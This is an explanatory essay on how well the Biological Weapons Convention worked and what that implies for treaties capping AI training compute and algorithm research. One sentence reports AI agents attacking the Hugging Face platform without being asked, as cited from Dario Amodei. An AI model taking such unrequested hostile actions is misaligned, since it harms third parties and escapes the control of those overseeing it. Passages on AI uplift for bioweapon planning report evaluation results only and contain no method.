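Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, surveyed biological weapons programmes from 1915 to 2015. According to Cross and Klotz (2021), in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, he found 15 countries with known programmes, four that probably had one and four that possibly did. Most of the known programmes were small and lasted only a few years, and the evidence for some comes from a single source. The number active at once peaked at possibly eight in 1990, fifteen years after the Convention took effect.

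Poor Toulabi (2021) makes a stricter count in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a political science thesis. He counts a country from the date its leaders decided to start a programme aimed at producing weapons, or from the first evidence of such work if no decision is known. He relied on open sources when they conflicted with government claims that nobody could check. By his dates, nine countries had programmes at some time between 1946 and 1974, and seven did between 1975 and 2010. He could not determine whether China had a programme.

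| Year | Active programmes | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1965 | 7 | Canada, Egypt, France, Israel, North Korea, Soviet Union, United States |
| 1975 | 5 | Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, Soviet Union |
| 1985 | 6 | Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, South Africa, Soviet Union |
| 1995 | 4 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Russia |
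| 2010 | 4 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Russia |

Rhodesia's programme ran from 1976 to 1979, between the dates the rows cover. Some of the other entries are open to dispute. For example, the American government said in 2015 that it had no information that Egypt was doing anything the Convention prohibits.

Britain, France, Canada and the United States had all given up their programmes before the Convention took effect, so it did not directly cause the largest fall in their number. New programmes became rarer afterwards. Five countries started one in the 29 years before 1975, but only Rhodesia and South Africa did so for the first time in the next 36 years, while Iraq revived an old one. This is consistent with the Convention discouraging newcomers, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

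Counts also depend heavily on how much evidence the researcher demands. An earlier dataset by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang listed 16 countries that had sought biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. When Poor Toulabi traced the sources, he found that many publications relied on the same few documents, often from governments, and repeated allegations until people treated them as facts. He removed nine of the 16 countries, including Cuba and Libya. Libya had promised in 2003 to give up a biological programme, but inspectors found no evidence of one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024).

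None of these counts measures research alone. If a defence ministry studied dangerous germs in secret for years without deciding to produce a weapon, it would not appear in the table.

### Programmes that nobody has found

The number of confirmed violations is a minimum. In a 2018 presentation, Carus noted that small programmes were hard to detect and that many were discovered only after they had ended. Carus (2017) also points out in *A Short History of Biological Warfare* that governments have destroyed some of the records and kept others classified.

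Short programmes are especially easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in any year. A programme that lasts three years has an 86 per cent chance of ending undiscovered (0.95³), while one that lasts fifteen years has a 46 per cent chance (0.95¹⁵). The known cases probably overrepresent long and large programmes.

A ban could also lower the number of known programmes by giving governments another reason to hide them. This effect may be small, because governments already kept their biological programmes highly secret before 1975.

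Accusations can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and the State Department reported that year that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2010 the department said that available information did not show Cuba doing anything the Convention forbids. The true number of violators could therefore lie between the number of proven cases and the number of accused states.

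### American findings on Russia, North Korea, China and Iran

The U.S. Department of State makes the most detailed current accusations in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The department uses "violation" when it has determined that a state broke its obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain.

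| Country | American finding | Reasons made public | The country's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Violation | It absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is renovating a military virus institute | Denies having an offensive programme |
| North Korea | Violation | It has a national weapons programme and can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use | Denied an accusation in 2015 and invited the US Congress to inspect the site |
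| China | Compliance concern | Its military institutions study toxins, and it has not shown that it eliminated an earlier weapons programme | Says it complies and never had an active programme |
| Iran | Compliance concern | It has not given up its intention to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes | Has publicly renounced biological weapons |

The department's finding on Russia has become much more severe. In 2010 it said it had no evidence that Russia's dual-use research was inconsistent with the Convention, and in 2020 it judged that only North Korea had an offensive programme. The public 2025 text contains too little evidence for outsiders to check the change, and some findings are in classified annexes. Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories makes the accusation plausible, but a renovated building could be used for either defence or attack.

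The case against Iran is weaker. The U.S. Department of State says Iran could use legitimate research to produce weapons agents if its leaders asked, but the department says it does not know whether they have ordered scientists to preserve this option. Many countries with a modern drug industry could do something similar. Iran has added to suspicion by submitting only two confidence-building returns since 2011, both incomplete.

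American law requires a new report every year, but it is unclear whether the department has published one in 2026.

### Other reasons for the fall in programmes

States had good reasons to give up biological weapons even without a treaty. Cross and Klotz argue that almost all countries accept the ban because they think the weapons have no military use, and that "it's easy to renounce a weapon category that has no practical value". Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and they may spread to the attacker's own side. UNIDIR (2000), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise says the Convention reflected Nixon's belief that the weapons had limited military value. It adds that few countries without pre-war research were known to have started programmes before the end of the Cold War, so biological weapons may never have been about to spread widely.

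Nuclear weapons gave the largest powers another way to deter an attack. The United States decided that this deterrent was enough and ended its biological weapons programme. Canada, whose research was closely tied to the American programme, stopped at about the same time. Poor Toulabi also found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less than half as likely to start a biological programme as otherwise similar countries without one.

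The fall after 1990 had different causes. Iraq lost a war and had to accept inspectors, and South Africa's outgoing government closed its programme as apartheid ended. Both would probably have happened without the Convention.

Low military value does not always stop a state from starting a secret biological weapons programme. In 1977 the South African defence scientist Jean de Villiers concluded that biological warfare would bring his country no advantage, except possibly in very limited and secret operations. Four years later South Africa began a programme that prepared poisons for assassinations. Security services can have uses for weapons that are useless on a battlefield, and a small assassination programme is harder to find than a factory that fills bombs.

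India, South Korea, the United States and several other countries ended their chemical weapons programmes when they signed and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. By contrast, Poor Toulabi found no state that gave up biological weapons as a direct result of the Biological Weapons Convention, though he thinks it plausible that the ban kept others from starting. Inspections may explain part of the difference, because a country giving up its chemical weapons could expect inspectors to check its rivals too. But the chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when many governments were ready to disarm.

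### The selection problem

Poor Toulabi also compared members of the Biological Weapons Convention with non-members. After allowing for wealth, alliances, borders and domestic unrest, he estimated that members were about a fifth as likely to start a biological weapons programme in a given year. The treaty may not have caused this difference, because governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in the weapons have the least reason to refuse.

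A simple example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that there are 100 states, of which 10 want biological weapons and 90 do not. Over some period, a state that wants them has a 20 per cent chance of starting a programme and any other state has a 1 per cent chance. The treaty changes neither figure. If 5 of the states that want the weapons join, along with 85 of the others, the expected results are:

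| Illustrative figures | Want the weapons | Do not want them | Expected programmes | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 members | 5 | 85 | 1.85 | 2.1 per cent |
| 10 non-members | 5 | 5 | 1.05 | 10.5 per cent |

Members could be about a fifth as likely as non-members to start a programme either because the treaty has an effect or because governments that don't want the weapons are more likely to join. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to know how much each government wanted the weapons before it joined, which governments seldom reveal. The estimate also rests on very few events, and the difference disappears when Horowitz and Narang's list of programmes replaces the stricter one.

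The sceptics' claim that only states with no interest in biological weapons comply may therefore be true, but it has not been proven. Iraq is some evidence against it, because it gave up its programme to escape sanctions, but Iraq also faced inspectors, which most parties to the Convention do not.

### What secrecy costs a programme

The weakest part of the sceptics' argument is the claim that undetected cheating has no drawbacks. The Soviet Union had to pay for cover businesses, and it could not deter enemies with weapons it denied having. A ban can create several other problems for an undiscovered programme.

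One way a ban can discourage secret research is through stigma. Carus takes the secrecy of programmes before 1975 as a sign that a strong taboo existed before the Convention. The Convention turned that taboo into a promise, so a leader who approves a programme breaks the promise and risks a scandal at home and abroad.

Recruitment also becomes harder. A government cannot advertise for weapons scientists, and those it hires cannot publish their best work. South Africa's front companies got around this, but according to Poor Toulabi, only a few of the about 160 technical employees at its two main laboratories knew about the offensive work. The others could do little to help solve weapons problems they did not know about.

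A ban also gives insiders better grounds to object, just as it gave other governments grounds to protest after Pasechnik's defection. If a weapons programme is illegal, a scientist accused of betraying a state secret by revealing it can reply that the government broke its word.

Suspected violators can also find it harder to buy equipment. The Australia Group, an informal association of mostly Western industrial countries, coordinates export controls on materials that could help a weapons programme. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons, and on four companies that supported such bodies. Such restrictions put more pressure on a country that depends on foreign suppliers than on Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions.

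If these burdens keep programmes small, a ban could reduce the danger without reducing the number of violators. Poor Toulabi judges that only the American and Soviet programmes had both the aim and the capacity to cause casualties on a nuclear scale. The American programme employed about 3,400 people during the Cold War, while Iraq's had around 100. But most programmes were also small before the Convention took effect in 1975, and the largest, the Soviet one, grew while it was in force.

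### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

Secrecy may damage a programme's skills most of all. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that outsiders exaggerate how easily a state or group can turn germs and published papers into a weapon. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, laboratory workers often learn to notice when something is going wrong by working beside a colleague.

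Teams hold much of this knowledge collectively, so it can be lost when people leave or managers keep groups apart. A secret programme harms its own work by dividing it so that few people know the whole plan. It also cannot openly consult outside specialists who might correct its mistakes.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It repeatedly tried to carry out biological attacks from 1990, but nobody is known to have died in any of them. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology but had little experience with the bacteria the cult chose. In 1993 members released what they thought was anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but scientists later identified it as a harmless vaccine strain.

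The cult chose people for their loyalty to its leader, Shoko Asahara, and its secrecy cut them off from experts who could have pointed out their mistakes. The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientific degrees are not enough, but it is weak evidence that the Convention works, because a cult planning mass murder would have worked in secret with or without a treaty. Aum was also only one group, and others have succeeded with simpler plans. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made more than 750 people ill in Oregon by contaminating restaurant food.

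Another weakness of a ban on weapons is that it cannot keep the skills needed to make them scarce if governments train many people for defence. American investigators concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He would have gained his skills openly and lawfully, through research that the Convention permits.

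### Evidence on AI assistance to novices

Better tools could weaken the barrier that Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Commercial kits and automated equipment already do some work that once required long practice. An AI model might weaken the barrier further by giving a secret group advice it cannot get from experienced colleagues. Test results in 2025 were mixed, depending on whether the tests measured advice or laboratory work.

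In April 2025 researchers published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. OpenAI's model o3 answered about 44 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. This suggests that a model can put into words some knowledge that people had considered tacit, though answering a question about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out.

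In its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), the AI company Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded them. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. The company designed and ran the trial itself, and a plan that gets a good grade might still fail in a laboratory.

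In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, and it published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on harmless tasks that resembled steps in virus research. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

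The laboratory trial is the most relevant evidence, and it supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that advice cannot easily replace practice. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and a determined group would have more time than the volunteers did.

States already have trained biologists, but AI might help them keep weapons research secret. The U.S. Department of State judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. Most secret programmes have come to light through defectors, and if such tools let a smaller team do the same work, fewer people would know about it and be able to defect.

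### The costs of an unverified ban

A ban that fails to stop a programme can also make other governments less alert to it. Christopher Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear Blindness* that the American renunciation of 1969 and the Convention caused Western governments "to go to sleep" to the possibility of biological weapons elsewhere. Davis had worked in British defence intelligence and helped to question Pasechnik, so he had seen how much his own side had missed. His criticism fits the Western response better than it fits American intelligence, which had suspected the Soviet Union for years before Pasechnik defected.

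The ban may also leave defenders with less knowledge. A country that closes its weapons programme gradually loses the people who can recognise one, and cautious lawyers may forbid experiments that would help replace their knowledge. The Convention's exception for protective work limits this loss, but a government that uses the exception freely looks more like a violator.

Suspicion is probably the most serious harm. Davis writes that the Soviet Union doubted the United States had really disarmed and regarded the Convention as a "worthless piece of paper". Inspections might have made such doubts harder to sustain. Cross and Klotz warn that secrecy around military biology can lead another country to start its own weapons programme.

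Governments would suspect one another even without a ban, and they could respond by building biological weapons openly and lawfully. Most of the harm from suspicion and false reassurance comes from the lack of reliable checks on compliance, so that harm is a better reason to add checks than to give up the ban.

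## What carries over to limits on AI capabilities

Some researchers want governments to ban the development of AI far more capable than people, through a treaty with the verification measures that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Limits on training would be easier to verify than limits on biological work, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The ban would also restrict research on better algorithms, which may leave little physical evidence.

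### The proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. Tens of thousands of people signed it. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

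A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its central rule would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

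| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |

The cap of 10²⁴ operations would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but using more than 10²³ operations to retrain one would be illegal.

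The draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because AI could keep improving through better algorithms if the treaty only capped compute.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the compute limits aims at superintelligence. A government accused under the Biological Weapons Convention can say that its germs are for a vaccine, but a developer who exceeded the compute limits could not escape by claiming a good purpose.

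Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he has become more cautious because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside each leading company, having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His essay links the goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter.

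Two months later Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic sells the kind of model that a ban would stop, so he has a commercial reason to prefer pacing. His worry that some states would ignore a pause is still serious, and the Soviet biological programme is an obvious precedent.

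### What governments have agreed

No government appears to have capped the size of training runs, but some laws use training compute to decide which developers must manage and report risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶.

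On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the accord covers more than the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to ban. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

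The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or standard way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. None of its four layers limits how capable a model may be or what a company may study.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

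Trump and President Xi Jinping met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but neither government appears to have confirmed it. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks planned for November.

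An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow, and he sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure. The Convention's confidence-building measures are yearly reports, which cannot show whether a party is complying.

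### Training runs and algorithm research

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. A small team might improve an algorithm by thinking of a better way to make those adjustments, trying it on small models and saving the result as a few pages of code.

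A compute cap resembles the nuclear test ban, which forbids one conspicuous step, while a ban on algorithm research is more like Iran's promise not to model nuclear explosions on computers.

| | Biological research | Large AI training runs | AI algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Under the Convention, developing and making weapons, but not research as such | In the MIRI draft, runs above 10²⁴ operations | In the MIRI draft, work that advances AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
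| Visible inputs | Ordinary laboratory equipment and supplies | Specialised chips, electricity and cooling | People, and enough chips for small experiments |
| Capable actors | Many universities, companies and governments | A small number of companies for the largest runs, many more near the cap | Thousands or tens of thousands of people |
| Commercial value | High in medicine and farming, none for banned weapons | Very high | Very high |
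| Defensive exemption | Yes, for protective purposes | None for runs above the cap | Exceptions for narrow, safe uses, but no general right to do defensive work |
| What would expose cheating | Defectors, purchase records, an outbreak | Missing chips, power use, inspections, insiders | Insiders, interviews, unexplained new methods |

The estimate of how many people could contribute to the restricted algorithm research comes from Scher and colleagues, who argue that governments could keep track of so small a group through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. As an indirect check, they also propose restricting developers of medium-sized models to approved methods. An unfamiliar method in one of those training runs would then be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This could catch a developer who used a discovery in a monitored run, but not a laboratory that saved its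 discoveries for later.

The research rule would also be hard to apply, even in good faith. A technique that lets a hospital train a model on fewer chips might also let an AI company build a more capable one, and the team that invents it may not know how far its effects extend. Inspectors would face the same dual-use problem as in a biological laboratory.

Amodei's embedded evaluators might do better than interviews, because they would see research as it happened. He wants them to have the same kind of access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company will adopt the idea. But these evaluators are invited in by a company to check its own promises, so they would learn nothing about a secret government laboratory. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, doubts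 that research will slow at all, though he said companies could withhold its results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Counting chips

Under most plans to verify a compute limit, governments would find the existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, keep large groups of them at declared sites, and check what they were being used for.

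Chips suit this kind of accounting better than germs do, because they do not multiply and a given number of them can perform only so many operations in a month. If an owner's declared work does not use up that capacity, inspectors can ask about the rest. Production is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and the most advanced factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

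Finding chips that have already left the factory is harder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used model, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A register that missed one chip in a hundred might still miss enough for a banned run.

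Remote sensing would help mainly with the largest sites. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run in 100 days, again with H100s working at 40 per cent of their rated speed:

| Size of run | Chips needed | Approximate power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes use |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts, as much as 300 homes use |

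Satellites and electricity records could probably reveal the larger site, but the smaller one could fit inside an ordinary commercial building. So the common claim that AI training is easy to see is true of the largest runs, but much less true of one just above MIRI's cap.

For this reason the draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. They would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Someone could try to evade the limit by dividing a training run among many small groups of chips. The draft counts chips with fast network links between them as one group, but researchers have been developing ways to train models over slower connections.

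Inspectors at a declared site would also have to learn what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the program.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the record.
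4. They rerun short parts of the training to confirm that the recorded data really produce the recorded weights.

This would let inspectors repeat part of the suspicious work and check the result, which they have no way to do in biology. But no one has shown that it works between rival governments. The owner of the chips could tamper with the fingerprints, and inspectors who reran part of the training would need access to data and weights that the developer wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first.

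Training may also be hard to tell from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, which is also what chips do when they serve customers. Inspectors who looked only at electricity use or network traffic could confuse the two. Because a data centre's legitimate workload also changes from day to day, inspectors would have to tolerate some false alarms or miss some violations.

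Political control of the inspections would matter as much as the technology. Under the draft, challenge inspections need approval from an executive council that initially consists of only the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either government could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block a biological investigation. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to monitor each other.

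Export controls complicate the bargain. They help the United States keep track of chips, and Amodei wants to maintain them against China while seeking cooperation on safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on the remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, as Global Times reported. China might reasonably ask why it should open its data centres to inspectors from a country that is trying to stop it from getting chips for them. The controls also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which would not appear in foreign suppliers' records.

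### How better algorithms erode a cap

A compute cap limits operations, but its purpose is to limit what AI can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need the following number after t years:

10²⁶ / gᵗ

| Years from now | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 16 |
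|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The capability would fit under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ after a little more than four years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster rate.

Governments could lower the cap each year to keep up, but they would also have to shrink the largest group of chips people may own without monitoring. If that limit had to shrink by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At a factor of 16, it would take one year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

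The lower rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, the compute needed for a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall to the cap in three to eight years.

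In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a single rate of algorithmic progress applies to all models. They tested individual improvements on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had found. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grew with the size of the training run. If they are right, small models have improved more slowly than Ho and colleagues' rate suggests, and a cap that kept models small would also lose effectiveness more slowly.

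Measuring how much compute a later model needs to match an earlier leader's test scores can give much higher rates, such as 16. These rates include gains from better training data and from training small models on larger models' answers, as well as from better algorithms. Developers may also have trained the later model on material that resembles the test. The source of the gain hardly matters to a government trying to limit capabilities, as long as the capability is real. But a ban on larger models would keep developers from training small models on the answers of new, better large ones, so the past rate might not continue.

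None of these estimates was made under a cap, and progress may be uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another discovery of that size could make a cap obsolete with little warning. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. If so, estimates that end in 2023 may be too low. But the calculation is about how little compute developers need to repeat something they already know how to do. It gives less reason to think they could reach a new capability with little compute.

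### Two readings of the biological record

Wasil and colleagues, who sought lessons for AI, treat the Convention's failure to stop the Soviet programme as a warning. On this reading, an AI treaty without strong verification would restrain the countries that keep their promises and help those that don't. Amodei objects to a pause out of a similar fear, though he applies it to pauses in general and still favours attempting international coordination.

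A more hopeful reading is that the Convention failed because of the nature of biology, and that AI is different because it depends on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance with international rules on such work, but that engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the tools.

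The two readings are compatible, and some people hold both. Peter Barnett worked with Wasil on the comparison and also co-wrote the MIRI draft, much of which is about verification. He and his co-authors evidently saw the Convention's weakness as a reason to design a stricter treaty.

The hopeful reading is persuasive for very large training runs over the next few years, but much weaker for algorithm research. Governments cannot treat the two separately. If secret research continues, each discovery lets a hidden developer do more with fewer chips, until the chips are too few to find. The verifiable cap on training runs would therefore slowly come to depend on research limits that inspectors could not verify.

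A compute cap without a research ban could still be useful if governments wanted only a delay. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let companies make them much safer. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year (g = 3), a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold back the capabilities that now take 10²⁶ FLOP for about four years. But MIRI expects the safety problems to be hard and wants a pause that could last for decades. A pause that long would depend mostly on a research ban, which couldn't be verified.

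### Where the comparison fails

Many governments gave up biological weapons because they saw little military use for them, but companies already earn large sums from AI and armed forces want it too. A leader considering cheating on an AI treaty would expect a much larger gain than Nixon gave up in 1969, so the threatened punishment would have to be larger or more certain. An AI treaty also lacks the early support from a few powerful governments that made the Biological Weapons Convention possible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't yet exist.

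The harm from a single violation may also differ. The Convention could do some good despite the Soviet programme, because a hidden stock of germs harms people only if someone uses it or it escapes. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could destroy humanity. By that standard, a treaty that stopped nine out of ten secret projects would still fail. People who expect AI to cause serious but limited harm can accept less complete verification, since they see each prevented or delayed project as a gain.

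The danger might also discourage cheating. A government that believed it could not control a superintelligence would have a selfish reason not to build one, just as Nixon had a reason to give up biological weapons because he thought their effects might be uncontrollable. But a government that doubted the danger would see its rivals' restraint as an opportunity. Agreement about the risk might therefore improve compliance more than extra inspections would. The US–China dialogue could help the two governments reach that agreement even if it never produces a treaty.

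People doing defensive work would also want exceptions to a limit on AI. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and researchers might ask to train more capable ones to study them. A government might also claim that it needed a powerful model to defend its networks against someone else's. The MIRI draft does not exempt either purpose above its cap. If negotiators added an exemption, inspectors would have to judge whether work was really defensive, as American officials tried to judge whether building a model of a germ bomb was.

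Secret AI projects may have fewer of the human sources who exposed the biological programmes. Such a project might need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, especially if AI systems did much of the research. Today's leading AI developers are easier to watch because they are mostly private companies whose staff change jobs and talk to reporters. If a state moved the work into a closed military institute, outsiders would see much less of it and leaks would be much less likely.

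Finally, a trained model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Inspectors could watch a country burn its nerve agent or cut up its bombs. They could also watch it delete a forbidden model, but they could not know whether another copy existed. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons, even though inspectors could dig up the physical remains. The difficulty of verifying deletion is the best argument for stopping a dangerous model before anyone trains it, while the work still requires chips that can be counted.
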